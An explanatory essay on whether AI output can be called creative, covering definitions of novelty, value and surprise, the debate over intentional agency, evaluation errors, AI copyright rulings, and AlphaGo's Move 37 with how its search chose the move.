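# Recognising creativity in AI systems, and what goes wrong when it is missed

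## What it means to call a machine's work creative

Artificial intelligence systems write stories, play board games, propose experiments and prove theorems, and people disagree about how much of this work should be called "creative". The dispute predates the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". People disagree partly because the word has several uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023) notes that people apply it to a person, a way of working or a product, and that most definitions start from the product.

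The answer has practical consequences. A company that assumes its software can never come up with anything new will have no plan for when it does. A laboratory that mistakes a copied or broken result for a discovery may lose months following it up.

### Novelty, value and surprise

Psychologists' standard definition of creativity requires something to be both novel and valuable. Novelty alone is not enough, because a random string of letters is almost certainly new, but nobody admires it. Immanuel Kant made this point in the eighteenth century when he remarked that there can be "original nonsense". "Valuable" has a broad meaning here, and can describe a joke as well as a bridge. Psychologists have also used "useful", "effective" and "appropriate to the task at hand".

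The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, proposed multiplying the scores for each quality in the definition instead of adding them. Someone who invents the wheel today has made something very useful but not novel, while an aeroplane made of cinderblocks is highly original but can't fly. Both inventions would look impressive if the scores were added, but multiplying them gives each a total of zero, which is what most people would want.

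Simonton's formula has another factor, surprise, which many authors include. He modelled the formula on American patent law, which requires an invention to be new, useful and "nonobvious" to someone with ordinary skill in the field. Creativity is then C = N × U × S, for novelty, utility and surprise, each running from 0 to 1. Without S, a competent professional who applies a standard method to a fresh case would rank with someone who finds an approach that professional training would never have suggested. Simonton's example is a pair of explanations for the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which failed to detect the ether, the medium in which light supposedly travelled. The Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction and Einstein's special relativity both explain the result with equivalent equations, so Simonton scores them equally on novelty and utility. Only the surprise term separates them, because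 the contraction was a patch on classical physics, while Einstein discarded some of its central premises.

No instrument measures these quantities, so the formula is best read as a claim about how they combine: if any one of them is zero, the result is zero. Surprise also depends on the observer. A result that surprises a newcomer may not surprise an expert who has seen a hundred like it. Patent law deals with this by fixing the observer in advance, and anyone who judges machines by how surprising their work is needs to do the same.

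Value is the more contested condition. Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity Without Value*, want to drop it. They describe a torturer who regularly devises new methods of torture, and see no contradiction in calling him creative. One reply, roughly Livingston's in *Explicating 'creativity'*, is that a creative achievement has to be an effective means to some end, but the end may be good, bad or indifferent. Hills and Bird answer with examples of ideas that don't work. Their torturer's new version of the rack kills its victims too quickly. Girolamo Saccheri's attempts of 1733 to prove Euclid's parallel postulate all failed and influenced nobody, yet historians of mathematics recognise them as creative. The astronomer William Herschel, who discovered Uranus, also believed that the Sun was cool and inhabited. The same imagination produced both ideas, so it seems odd to call it creative only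 when it was right.

The Herschel argument is a good one about minds, but it is weaker for products, where somebody has to decide whether a particular proposal deserves more time and money, and a failed proof counts as a failure. Livingston's version seems the most useful for judging the output of machines. It excludes the failed proof but includes a new and effective way of breaking into a computer network. An overseer would very much want to recognise such a method, but couldn't call it creative under a definition that required moral goodness.

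### New to whom, and new in what way

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew the two distinctions that most later writers on machine creativity use. One is between ideas that are new to their maker and ideas that are new to history. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but it would be mean to deny that the girl's remark was imaginative. Her idea is new to her, while Shakespeare's was, as far as anyone knows, also new to history. Any idea that is new to history must be new to its maker, but the reverse isn't true.

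Livingston clarifies this with three high jumpers. In 1961 Valeriy Brumel became the first person to clear 2.23 metres, using the familiar straddle technique. Richard Fosbury won Olympic gold in 1968 by jumping with his back to the bar. Debbie Brill, in Canada, worked out a similar backward jump about two years after Fosbury developed his. It seems wrong to call Brumel's record jump creative, because his method wasn't new. Brill's method was creative even though Fosbury's came first, because she developed it independently.

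The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a program's work as new to the program if it differs from what the program has produced before. By that measure, a system does something new the first time it reproduces a poem from its training text. Livingston's condition, that the achievement must not depend on knowledge of someone else's earlier achievement, fits this case better. Checking it means searching the training data, which outsiders often cannot see.

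Boden's other distinction concerns the kind of thinking involved:

- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Boden's example is the cartoonists who drew Ken Livingstone, a mayor of London known for a fondness for newts, as a newt. Random pairing is not enough, since the reader has to be able to find the link.
- **Exploratory creativity** searches a set of possibilities whose rules are already in place. Boden compares it to leaving the motorway for a small road that was on the map all along, although the driver had never noticed it.
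- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules, so that ideas become possible which were not possible before. On the map, this is re-routing the motorway. In music, Arnold Schoenberg did it by dropping the requirement that a piece begin and end in the same key.

Boden regards the transformational cases as the deepest, but the boundaries between her categories are blurry. A transformation becomes an exploration if the old rules are described loosely enough, and some psychologists, going back to William James, have held that all creative thinking is fundamentally combination.

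### "It only recombines its training data"

This is probably the most common reason people give for denying that AI output is creative. Assessing it requires a rough idea of how the systems work.

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the values to make the token that came next more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same request can produce different answers.

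In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes the behaviour that led to high reward more likely. A game-playing program might get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and nobody has to show it a winning move. Developers now train language models this way too, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. They compare the finished systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If the rule checks answers against a list written in advance, a good answer missing from the list counts as a failure.

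The claim that a system "only recombines" can mean several different things. Sometimes people mean that the system copies, which does happen. *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which language models reproduced large amounts of their training text. A copied passage is not creative on any definition above, but copying is a fact about particular outputs, and a search can establish it case by case.

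Combinational creativity means putting existing parts together, so it is no objection that every part of a machine's output existed before, as others argue. The same is true of nearly everything written in English. The work's creativity depends on whether the combination has a point.

The more serious version of the claim is that the output always falls between the examples in the training data and never beyond them. Ismayilzada and colleagues describe a scale from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Interpolation averages or blends known examples, as when a player builds a winning chess strategy out of existing ones. Extrapolation goes beyond them, to a chess move unrelated to any known move. Invention would be coming up with chess itself. In 2024 Ismayilzada and colleagues thought it unclear whether the impressive results of language models came from real generalisation or from powerful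 interpolation and memory. Their doubt concerned the models of that year, and later results could settle it. The claim is also much weaker for systems that learn by reinforcement, because they learn from their own trials as well as from human examples, and those trials can go beyond anything in the examples.

### The output, the system and the author

People often confuse three questions: whether an output is creative, whether the system that produced it is creative, and whether that system deserves the credit or legal authorship.

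One answers the question about the output by comparing the product with what existed before. On a product-first view, nothing else is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls passing this test behaving "as if" creative, and concludes that several programs had already done so, including Harold Cohen's AARON, whose drawings and paintings hung in the Tate.

Calling the system creative is a further step, since one good result might be luck. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) argues that people who call something creative are inferring that its internal organisation gives it the ability to produce novel, valuable and surprising things in other circumstances too. On this account, repeated success would be good evidence of that ability, while a single success would be weak evidence. For people who hold a process-first view, it also matters how the work was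 produced. Many of them accept the intentional agency condition, which says that only a being that acts on conscious intentions can be creative. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (Zeng, 2026) does not require consciousness, but does require that the system represent its surroundings, identify what is wrong there, observe the effects of its actions and revise its knowledge. Evaluating outputs alone could not establish all of this. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) considered whether computers could "really" be creative to be a philosophical question, not a scientific one. That may be right, but much useful work doesn't depend on the answer. For example, someone who has to predict what a system will do needs to know what it is able to do, and can learn that by testing it.

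Authorship is a separate question, and courts have ruled on it without addressing the other two. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler sought American copyright for "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture that his program, the "Creativity Machine", had made on its own. Bomboy reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026) that the Copyright Office refused, an appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. The appeals court had held that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) that the Supreme Court can still take up the issue in a later case. Under a human-authorship rule, an application like Thaler's can fail however new or good the picture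 is. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that India's copyright office rejected an application naming an AI system, DABUS, as the author, but accepted that AI-generated work can have copyright.

### Two ways of being wrong

People can misapply a stated criterion for creative output in two ways. A false negative is a failure to recognise output that meets the criterion, and a false positive is credit for output that fails it, perhaps because it is a copy or doesn't work. Without a stated criterion, a disagreement about whether output is creative is only a difference of taste, so neither side has made an error.

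| | False negative | False positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer** | Discards a working solution as a malfunction, and builds no safeguard against methods that nobody on the team thought of | Builds on a result that later fails, and stops looking for a real solution |
| **Evaluator** | Marks a valid answer wrong and reports the system as weaker than it is | Reports an ability the system lacks, for instance because the test answers were in its training data |
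| **Regulator** | Writes rules for a weaker system than the one in use, and requires safeguards too late | Spends effort restricting an ability that does not exist, or lets the system do work it cannot do |

Accepting a useless result is an easier error to discover than rejecting a good one. People usually notice that a result is useless when they try to use it, but they may never discover that a rejected result was good, because nobody goes back to check.

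Whether a verdict on creativity is an error can depend on details that people rarely spell out. Suppose a hospital pharmacy asks a language model for a better way to load its delivery vans, and the model suggests a method that cuts the number of trips by a fifth. The method is new to the pharmacists, but an operations researcher recognises it as something a colleague published in 1974. Whether it is new to the model depends on whether the 1974 paper, or some description of it, was in the training data. The new loading order also leaves refrigerated medicines in a warm van for an extra hour, so the method is valuable as a way of saving trips but may be worthless as a way of delivering medicines. The pharmacists, the researcher and the person who pays for the fuel could each give a different verdict on the same output without being mistaken about the facts.

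## Whether creativity requires intention

In 2010, the philosopher Berys Gaut described a case in which someone accidentally knocks over a set of paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original picture. The picture is novel and valuable, but Gaut would not call it creative, nor the person who caused the spill. *Creativity in the Age of AI* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) counts this case among the strongest counterexamples to the standard definition of creativity.

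Gaut holds that a tree isn't creative, even if it grows an elegant and distinctive canopy, because it has no beliefs or desires and so isn't acting at all. If Gaut is right, a language model without intentions isn't creative either, however good its poems are.

### From the spilled paint to a general condition

The paint case is the usual support for the intentional agency condition. Written out, the argument goes like this:

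1. The spilled-paint picture is novel and valuable.
2. Neither the picture nor the person who knocked over the paints is creative.
3. So novelty and value are not enough for creativity.
4. What the case lacks is someone who meant to make the picture.
5. So creativity requires intentional agency.

Theorists who deny that AI can be creative add that today's systems have no intentions of the required kind.

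The doubtful step is the claim that the spill isn't creative because it lacks intention. The spill also lacks skill, understanding and any prospect of happening again, and the absence of any of these might explain why people don't call it creative. Fernandez (2025), in *Emerging Ideas*, a master's thesis in philosophy, makes the same objection to a parallel argument about snowflakes, which are new and beautiful but not creative. Snowflakes show that creativity requires something besides novelty and value, but not that it requires agency.

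Another of Gaut's cases suggests that intention is not enough for creativity. Helliwell explains in *Can AI create with flair* that Gaut also excludes people who find something original and valuable by mechanically trying every combination available to them. The example is Charles Goodyear, who mixed raw rubber with one material after another on the way to discovering vulcanisation, the process that makes rubber durable. Goodyear intended to improve rubber, but Gaut objects that his search showed no skill or understanding. Helliwell notes that the example is a poor one, because Goodyear reportedly made the discovery by accidentally dropping a mixture onto a hot surface.

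### Praise and responsibility

In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes offer a reason to think that creativity requires agency. They argue that calling something creative praises it, and that praise is appropriate only where someone is responsible for what happened. An accident doesn't earn anyone that praise, because nobody is responsible for it in the relevant way.

They support this with sentences that sound wrong. "That sunset is creative" is close to nonsense, although a sunset can be beautiful. It is also odd to say that Picasso's *Guernica* is creative but no one is responsible for it, or that special relativity is creative but Einstein can't be credited for it. They also argue that someone asked why Jackson Pollock's *White Light* is creative would probably describe how Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor. They then imagine a world whose inhabitants produce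 useful and beautiful things by pure instinct, as easily as people breathe, and judge that it would contain no creativity.

Paul and Stokes say that none of these arguments is conclusive alone, though they think the combination is strong. The arguments are hard to apply to AI because their examples are too easy. Everyone knows that Picasso painted *Guernica*, so a sentence denying that anyone was responsible for it sounds wrong for that reason alone. A useful test sentence would be something like "that proof is creative, but nobody intended it", and competent speakers disagree about whether that sounds wrong. The world of instinctive makers is a closer comparison, but someone who thinks unintended work can be creative would reject the verdict.

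The premise about praise is also open to question. People approve of many things without holding anyone responsible for them, as when they call a sunset beautiful. Pearson and colleagues propose that "creative" expresses endorsement in general and becomes praise only when the thing endorsed is a human agent.

Fernandez discusses the philosopher Susan Wolf's better version of the responsibility argument. If you admire an abstract composition in a friend's studio and the friend tells you it came from a spilled bucket, you give the friend less credit. Wolf explains that this is because the composition no longer reflects anything about the friend's character. Similarly, someone who deliberately shoves another passenger while boarding a train reveals something about themselves, perhaps impatience, even if nobody thinks the shove deserves punishment, while an accidental shove reveals nothing.

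Fernandez replies that only a community can give this kind of credit, so such credit can't be necessary for ideas that are new only to their maker. Fernandez seems to confuse receiving credit with deserving it, since someone who solves a problem alone and tells nobody may still deserve credit. A better reply starts from Wolf's explanation, which requires the work to reflect lasting characteristics of its maker. Fernandez takes such characteristics to require agency, but a trained network also has lasting characteristics that shape everything it produces, whether or not it has intentions. The argument may therefore better support requiring stable ability than requiring conscious purpose.

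### The case for denying that AI is creative

The psychologist Mark Runco is one of the most influential deniers of AI creativity. Runco (2025), in *The Misleading Definition of Creativity Suggested by AI*, calls what generative AI does "pseudo-creativity", a term earlier psychologists used for things that look creative but don't come from a creative process. Runco accepts that AI output can satisfy the standard definition of creativity, but argues that AI has no self to express and no intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the work itself. Runco also argues that AI doesn't find its own problems, since it generates hypotheses only when someone prompts it. Runco's review of *The Hard Problems of AI* (2025) adds that AI lacks intentionality, or mindful choice, as when a person keeps exploring instead of taking the first solution that comes to mind.

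Runco compares AI to a submarine, which moves through water as a swimmer does but makes no decisions. Describing how a submarine moves would not help anyone teach swimming. This is a good reason for teachers to care about process. A student who hands in a polished essay from a chatbot has shown less creative potential than one who hands in a rougher essay they worked out alone.

Runco reasons that if AI can satisfy the standard definition of creativity, the definition must be too liberal. This is a weaker reason for changing it. Fernandez objects that an earlier paper by Runco sets out to revise the definition to exclude AI, without arguing that AI ought to be excluded.

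Unlike the other items on Runco's list, problem finding can be observed. Nobody knows how to test for a self, but an evaluator can give a system a vague brief and see whether it finds a problem worth solving. Runco's claim that AI has to be prompted was about systems from 2025 and earlier, and it may not hold for newer ones.

Others who deny that AI is creative give different accounts of what it lacks. Kharkhurin and Corazza (2026), in *The authenticity gap*, think generative AI can take part in creative work as a tool, but lacks the experience on which authentic human creativity rests. The philosopher Brainard, in "The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation", thinks it lacks curiosity. Pearson and colleagues regard intentional agency as more basic than curiosity, imagination or flair, because those usually presuppose it.

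Some deniers say that people who find AI creative are anthropomorphising it, imagining a human-like purpose behind human-looking output. Langland-Hassan reports in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence* that the writer Erik Hoel compares this to seeing faces in rock formations. Pearson and colleagues accept that there may be some projection, but cite a survey in which only a small minority of people took AI to be conscious. In any case, the charge concerns people's beliefs about the maker, and a pump designed by an AI system still works even if people are wrong about what went on inside the system.

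A further argument is that the intention behind AI output belongs to the people who wrote the prompt or built the system. Pearson and colleagues answer the part about prompts with the example of Napoleon, who asked Jacques-Louis David to paint him calm on a fiery horse. Nobody credits Napoleon with the painting's creativity, and a typical prompt contributes about as much as his request did.

Whether a program's novelty comes from its builders depends on the kind of program. Langland-Hassan agrees that if a programmer writes out every if-then rule, the novelty lies in the list of rules. But training adjusts a neural network's values, so a network that learns to produce convincing pictures of goats follows a rule that nobody wrote and perhaps nobody knows. Its developers intended it to make good pictures but had no particular picture in mind, just as the developers of the Go program AlphaGo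 did not have its unfamiliar strategies in mind.

If neither the prompter nor the developer supplied the creative idea, a defender of the intentional agency condition has to say that nobody did. This position is consistent, but it implies that a new and valuable idea can appear without creativity. Gaut already accepts this for the spilled paint, but it is harder to accept for a system that can produce such ideas repeatedly.

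### The case for accepting it

The psychologist Teresa Amabile puts the product first. In a 2020 article that Pearson and colleagues quote, she argued that people can judge how creative something is without being told who or what made it, and that it counts as creative if they find it novel for its domain and suited to some task or problem. But in a 1996 book that Paul and Stokes cite, she also considered process. She required creative work to be heuristic, meaning that there is no clear and readily identifiable path to the solution. The two positions are compatible if the judges ask whether the task had an obvious path, which they can do without knowing who completed it.

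Others require agency but not consciousness. Pearson and colleagues mention a small minority of researchers who have explored this possibility for computer systems, but disagree with them because they consider consciousness essential to intentional agency. Zeng uses "intention" operationally, to mean goal-directed action that is sensitive to its consequences, and allows the goal to come from outside the system. Langland-Hassan suggests that a system whose only aim is to carry out its user's wishes might be compared to an artist working for a patron. Some AI systems may already have intentions on these definitions, but none do on Pearson and colleagues' definition, so the two sides could disagree about whether a system has intentions even if they agreed on everything it does.

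If creativity requires consciousness, then uncertainty about whether AI can be conscious is also uncertainty about whether it can be creative. The Cambridge philosopher Tom McClelland, profiled in Thought Economics, argues for agnosticism about whether AI could be conscious. Anyone who accepts both his agnosticism and the intentional agency condition should also be agnostic about AI creativity, neither confidently denying it, as Runco does, nor confidently attributing it.

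Langland-Hassan tries to avoid the problem by arguing that human creativity doesn't require conscious intention either. Paul Simon has described consciously trying not to think about what a song should say. Neil Young stops writing as soon as he notices himself thinking, and starts again when an idea arrives. Langland-Hassan concludes that songs written this way can be creative without being intentionally generated.

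That seems to put them in the same category as the spilled paint, but Langland-Hassan answers with the idea of tuning. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, it is no accident that the notes harmonise, even if you weren't aiming at any of them. Neil Young's experiences and genes have tuned him to be the songwriter he is. Training tunes a neural network in a comparable way, by setting millions of values, so its output, like his songs, may be unintended without being a fluke.

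The songwriters are an imperfect example, because Neil Young does sit down to write a song and presumably decides which ideas to keep. Someone who accepts the intentional agency condition can therefore find intention at both the start and the end of the process. Gaut's notion of "flair", as Paul and Stokes describe it, includes this kind of ongoing evaluation. But the guitar example shows that "unintended" and "accidental" are different things, and the argument from the paint case depends on treating them as the same.

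Theorists who agree that process matters disagree about whether intention should guide it. Paul and Stokes list several who think that too much intention gets in the way. Donald Campbell and Dean Keith Simonton hold that creative thinking must be partly blind, meaning that people generate ideas without knowing which will turn out to be good. Maria Kronfeldner requires spontaneity, which means some independence from intentional control and from what the person already knew.

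*On the Creativity of AI Agents* takes a middle position. It separates functional creativity, which shows in the output, from "ontological" creativity, which concerns the underlying process and its social and personal side. It concludes that agents built on language models have functional creativity, though not at its most sophisticated levels, and still lack key aspects of the ontological kind.

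### Replacing intention with ability

Pearson and colleagues ask what purpose the intentional agency condition serves. People who are called creative often receive money and status as well as approval. Requiring intention helps avoid wasting these resources on flukes, such as by giving a stipend to a painter whose one good picture was an accident. The condition worked well enough when people were the only makers considered, because a person who did something on purpose could usually do it again.

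Generative AI breaks that connection because it repeatedly produces novel and valuable things and, in the authors' view, intends none of them. They therefore replace intention with consistency, defining an object as creative if it is novel, valuable and the product of a system that can consistently generate novel and valuable things. This consistency points to the underlying ability they discuss in *Creativity Reconsidered*.

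The paint case can then be explained without reference to intention. The spill gives no reason to expect another good picture, so neither the picture nor the person is creative. If the same person learned to produce good pictures by knocking over paints, both the person and the pictures would be creative.

Consistency here is not simply a high success rate. Pearson and colleagues mean that there are grounds, which vary with the context, for expecting more work of similar quality. An evaluator could look for such grounds in at least six places:

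- Repeated performance, preferably on tasks that differ from one another.
- Variation that isn't random. A program that prints random words will eventually print a good line, but its next line will be no better for it.
- Responsiveness. If the request changes, the output should change to suit it, as the work of generative AI does and a paint spill does not.
- Design. Knowing how developers built and trained a system can give a reason to expect success before anyone has seen much of its work.
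- Apparent intention, such as a stated goal that the system keeps pursuing when its first attempt fails.
- Apparent understanding, such as an explanation of why a solution works that also holds up in a new case.

In this list, intention is no longer a condition for creativity, but it still counts as evidence of ability. The paint case may be so persuasive because, among people, a lack of intention is usually a good sign that a success won't be repeated.

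A system's explanation of its creative choices is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, why it had written a poem the way it did. It gave a fluent list of artistic decisions, including an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymed AABB. An evaluator can test understanding better by changing the task and seeing whether the system adapts.

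The proposal's definition of creative objects has a weakness. It makes a poem's creativity depend on what else its source can produce, so two identical poems could get different verdicts. Amabile's judges, who don't know where the work came from, could never fully apply this definition. It seems simpler to judge the output by its novelty and value, and to use consistency only for judging the system.

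Pearson and colleagues also argue that ordinary usage is shifting towards their view. They searched for the phrases "AI creates", "scientist creates" and "painter creates" in Google's corpus of books published from 1900 to 2022, and in a collection of online news from 2010 to 2022. "AI creates" became more common in both, with a sharp rise in books from about 2017. They think this weakens the claim, common among defenders of the intentional agency condition, that calling AI creative goes against normal usage.

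This evidence is suggestive at best. Saying that AI creates something doesn't imply that AI is creative, since storms create damage too, and the search would count even a sentence such as "AI creates new risks for banks". The news figures are absolute counts, so they could rise just because newspapers were writing more about AI. The data also end in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The authors concede that some uses may be metaphorical, unreflective or even critical, and that the trend doesn't show the usage to be correct. The trend does make it harder to claim that all competent speakers share the intuition behind the condition, but that is a modest result, and the argument from consistency doesn't depend on it.

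### A stricter account

In June 2026, Zeng set out ten requirements for "genuine" machine creativity, which go considerably beyond consistency. Zeng considers them necessary but not sufficient, and a system can meet them to different degrees. The two most relevant here are that the system must find problems for itself, instead of only receiving them from people, and that it must evaluate the consequences of what it does. A related requirement is "rescoping", which means that the system uses those consequences to revise its view of what is relevant. For Zeng, this is the key difference between creativity and routine optimisation, because a system that can't do it keeps searching within the same frame.

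In the case of the hospital pharmacy that asked a language model for a better way to load its vans, Pearson and colleagues would ask whether the model could be expected to find good solutions to other problems of this sort. Zeng would also ask whether it could have noticed by itself that the loading was inefficient, and whether it would have found out that the refrigerated medicines were now spending an extra hour in the warm. A model that produced the plan and stopped there would fail both of Zeng's tests, although the plan might be new and save a fifth of the trips.

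These standards are demanding, given how freely people call each other creative. A composer who writes to commission and never attends the performance could still be creative. Zeng also includes ethical and social constraints in the requirements, so a system that found an ingenious way to do harm would count as less genuinely creative, but an overseer would still need to know about its ingenuity. The account is nevertheless useful as a list of abilities to test separately. A system that finds its own problems will sometimes act on things nobody asked about, and one that doesn't check consequences needs someone else to check them.

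### What makes a difference to an evaluator

A solution has the same effects whether or not anyone intended it. Whether the new loading plan spoils the medicines does not depend on the model having a conscious purpose or an operational goal. Runco could agree with Amabile about every measurement of the plan and still call it pseudo-creative. An evaluator can decide whether to use the plan without resolving that disagreement.

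In some exceptions, intention is part of what people value or need to establish. Pearson and colleagues would keep the intentional agency condition for love letters and eulogies, which are supposed to express what their author feels. They would also keep it for psychologists who study human creativity and don't want chatbot answers in their data, and for courts that assign legal responsibility.

Everyone else risks inferring from "it isn't really creative" that "it won't come up with anything we haven't thought of". The first claim may be true on some definition of creativity, but the second is a prediction about output, and arguments about whether the system is conscious or deserves praise don't support it. An evaluator who makes that prediction needs evidence of what the system can do.

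Goal-directedness in the operational sense does matter for that prediction. Suppose the pharmacists forbid the new loading order because the van is warm. A system that found the plan by chance is unlikely to produce another one as good, but a system that searches for ways to cut the number of trips may well find a different plan, which the pharmacists will also have to check.

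## AlphaGo's Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. Move 37 of the second game, played on 10 March, has become the standard example of machine creativity. It is also a well-documented false negative, because experts watching live took it for a mistake and then changed their minds.

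In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side away from the edge, to press that stone down towards the edge. AlphaGo played one on the fifth line from the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, explains that Go players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. A higher one seems to give the opponent too much territory underneath.

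One commentator called Move 37 "a very strange move" and another said "I thought it was a mistake", according to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a *Wired* report from the match. Michael Redmond, the professional commentating in English, put the stone on a demonstration board and then moved it, apparently thinking that someone had entered it wrongly. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Staff in DeepMind's London office who had helped build AlphaGo spent the next hour or two trying to work out the move's purpose. AlphaGo won the game.

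### How the program chose it

A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo narrowed the search. The paper covers the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, but the version that played Lee had the same main parts.

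The first part, the policy network, predicts what a strong human player would do. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an internet Go server. It could then predict the human's move 57% of the time in positions it had not seen.

The second part, the value network, estimates who is winning. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. So they improved a copy of the policy network by reinforcement learning against earlier versions of itself, then had it play millions of games against itself. They trained the value network to predict the winner of these games, using 30 million positions, each from a different game.

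The third part is a tree search, which simulates possible continuations. At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest total of Q + u. Q is the average result of the simulations that have already gone through that move. The bonus u is larger for moves that the policy network considers likely and smaller for moves that the search has already tried often:

u ∝ P / (1 + N)

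P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of earlier visits. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program scores it with the value network and quickly plays the game to the end with a cruder move predictor. It combines the score with the result of that game and updates Q for every move that led to the position. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

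The search can thus overrule the prediction of human play. Suppose the policy network gives a conventional move a probability of 0.2 and a strange one 0.0001. The conventional move starts with a bonus 2,000 times larger, but its bonus shrinks with each visit, and after about 2,000 visits the two bonuses are equal. Once the search tries the strange move, it stops trying it if the simulations go badly, but if they go well, Q rises and the search keeps returning to the move, which may become the most visited on the board.

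### Thirteen bits of surprise

After the game, Silver looked up the probability that AlphaGo had given to a human playing Move 37, which was one in ten thousand. This was the program's estimate, based on the human games in its training, not a count of how often people had played such a move.

Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability p as −log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit. Move 37, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, carries about 13.3 bits, slightly more than thirteen heads in a row. This gives a number, at least for one observer, for the surprise term in Simonton's formula for creativity.

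Improbable moves are easy to find. There were 325 empty points on the board when AlphaGo played Move 37. If the policy network had given 99% of its probability to twenty sensible moves, the other 305 would have shared the remaining 1%, for an average of about one in 30,000, or 15 bits. Nearly all of those moves would have been bad, so a beginner's blunder can be more surprising than Move 37.

Move 37 stood out because it was good, and the evidence for this during the game was the program's own evaluation, from the value network and the simulated games. Later programs' evaluations support this, but they also suggest that the move's reputation is somewhat inflated. The main developer of KataGo, a stronger open-source Go program, wrote in *what was so great about move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that modern programs' evaluation of the position hardly changes over Move 37 and the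 next few moves, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options that were about equally good. Silver's remark that the move "ended up winning the game" therefore seems too strong. The move was still valuable, because it was as good as the best alternatives even though experts thought it was bad.

The developer adds that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, which is only 2 bits of surprise. The two figures measure different things, because AlphaGo's policy network was predicting human players' moves, while KataGo learned mainly from playing itself. A move that was almost unthinkable by the standards of human play in 2016 can therefore be fairly ordinary for a modern program.

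People can also play moves as improbable as move 37. Google gave the same probability, one in ten thousand (about 13 bits), for Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won.

### Silver's case for self-play

Silver argues that learning by self-play is itself a creative process. The system keeps trying variations, and it adopts and builds on those that work better than what it was doing before. Silver calls these improvements "micro discoveries" and says that after millions of them, nobody should be surprised that the system has learned things people don't know.

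His best evidence comes from AlphaGo Zero, a later program that learned without human games. It started with the rules and random play, and eventually won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. Silver and his colleagues watched what it learned over 40 days of training. Human players have long studied joseki, standard sequences of corner moves that leave both sides with a fair result. AlphaGo Zero found the joseki that people used, then dropped some in favour of its own. Silver says professionals now study its new joseki and play them in top competitions.

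In Boden's terms, the joseki that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered were new to the program but not to history. It couldn't have copied them, because it had no human games to learn from. Its replacements for the human joseki were, as far as anyone knows, new to history as well. It also learned things in a different order from people. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), it understood ladders, a kind of capturing sequence that human beginners learn almost immediately, only much later in training.

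Gaut holds that mechanically trying every combination isn't creative. This objection doesn't seem to apply to self-play programs such as AlphaGo, which don't try every combination, although that doesn't settle how much AlphaGo understood. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than the chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov, because it chose them better. KataGo's developer doubts that brute force could find Move 37 at all, because there were no sharp tactics to calculate and the difficulty lay in judging whether the resulting shapes would be useful 50 or 100 moves later.

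### Whether AlphaGo had insight

Psychologists who study animals have a similar problem, since they can't ask their subjects what they were thinking. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, applies their methods to AlphaGo. In one animal experiment, food hangs from a perch on a long string. Some ravens solve this at the first attempt by pulling up a length of string, standing on it, and pulling again. Researchers who call this insight usually cite the ability to simulate actions before performing them and a general understanding of how objects behave.

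People can easily give an animal too much credit. In 2002 a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. This looked like sudden insight, but she may have been following a routine, because researchers later found that making hooked tools is part of her species' natural behaviour.

Halina thinks AlphaGo has the first ability. Its tree search tests moves in simulated games without committing to them, and a bonus for rarely visited moves leads it to explore beyond those that worked in training. But AlphaGo lacks the second ability. Its networks accept only a 19 × 19 board, and it learned under one set of scoring rules. Tibetan Go gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners. A human player can usually adapt after hearing this rule, but AlphaGo can't. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero can learn chess as well as Go, but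 it has to train again for each game, and what it learns in one doesn't transfer to the other.

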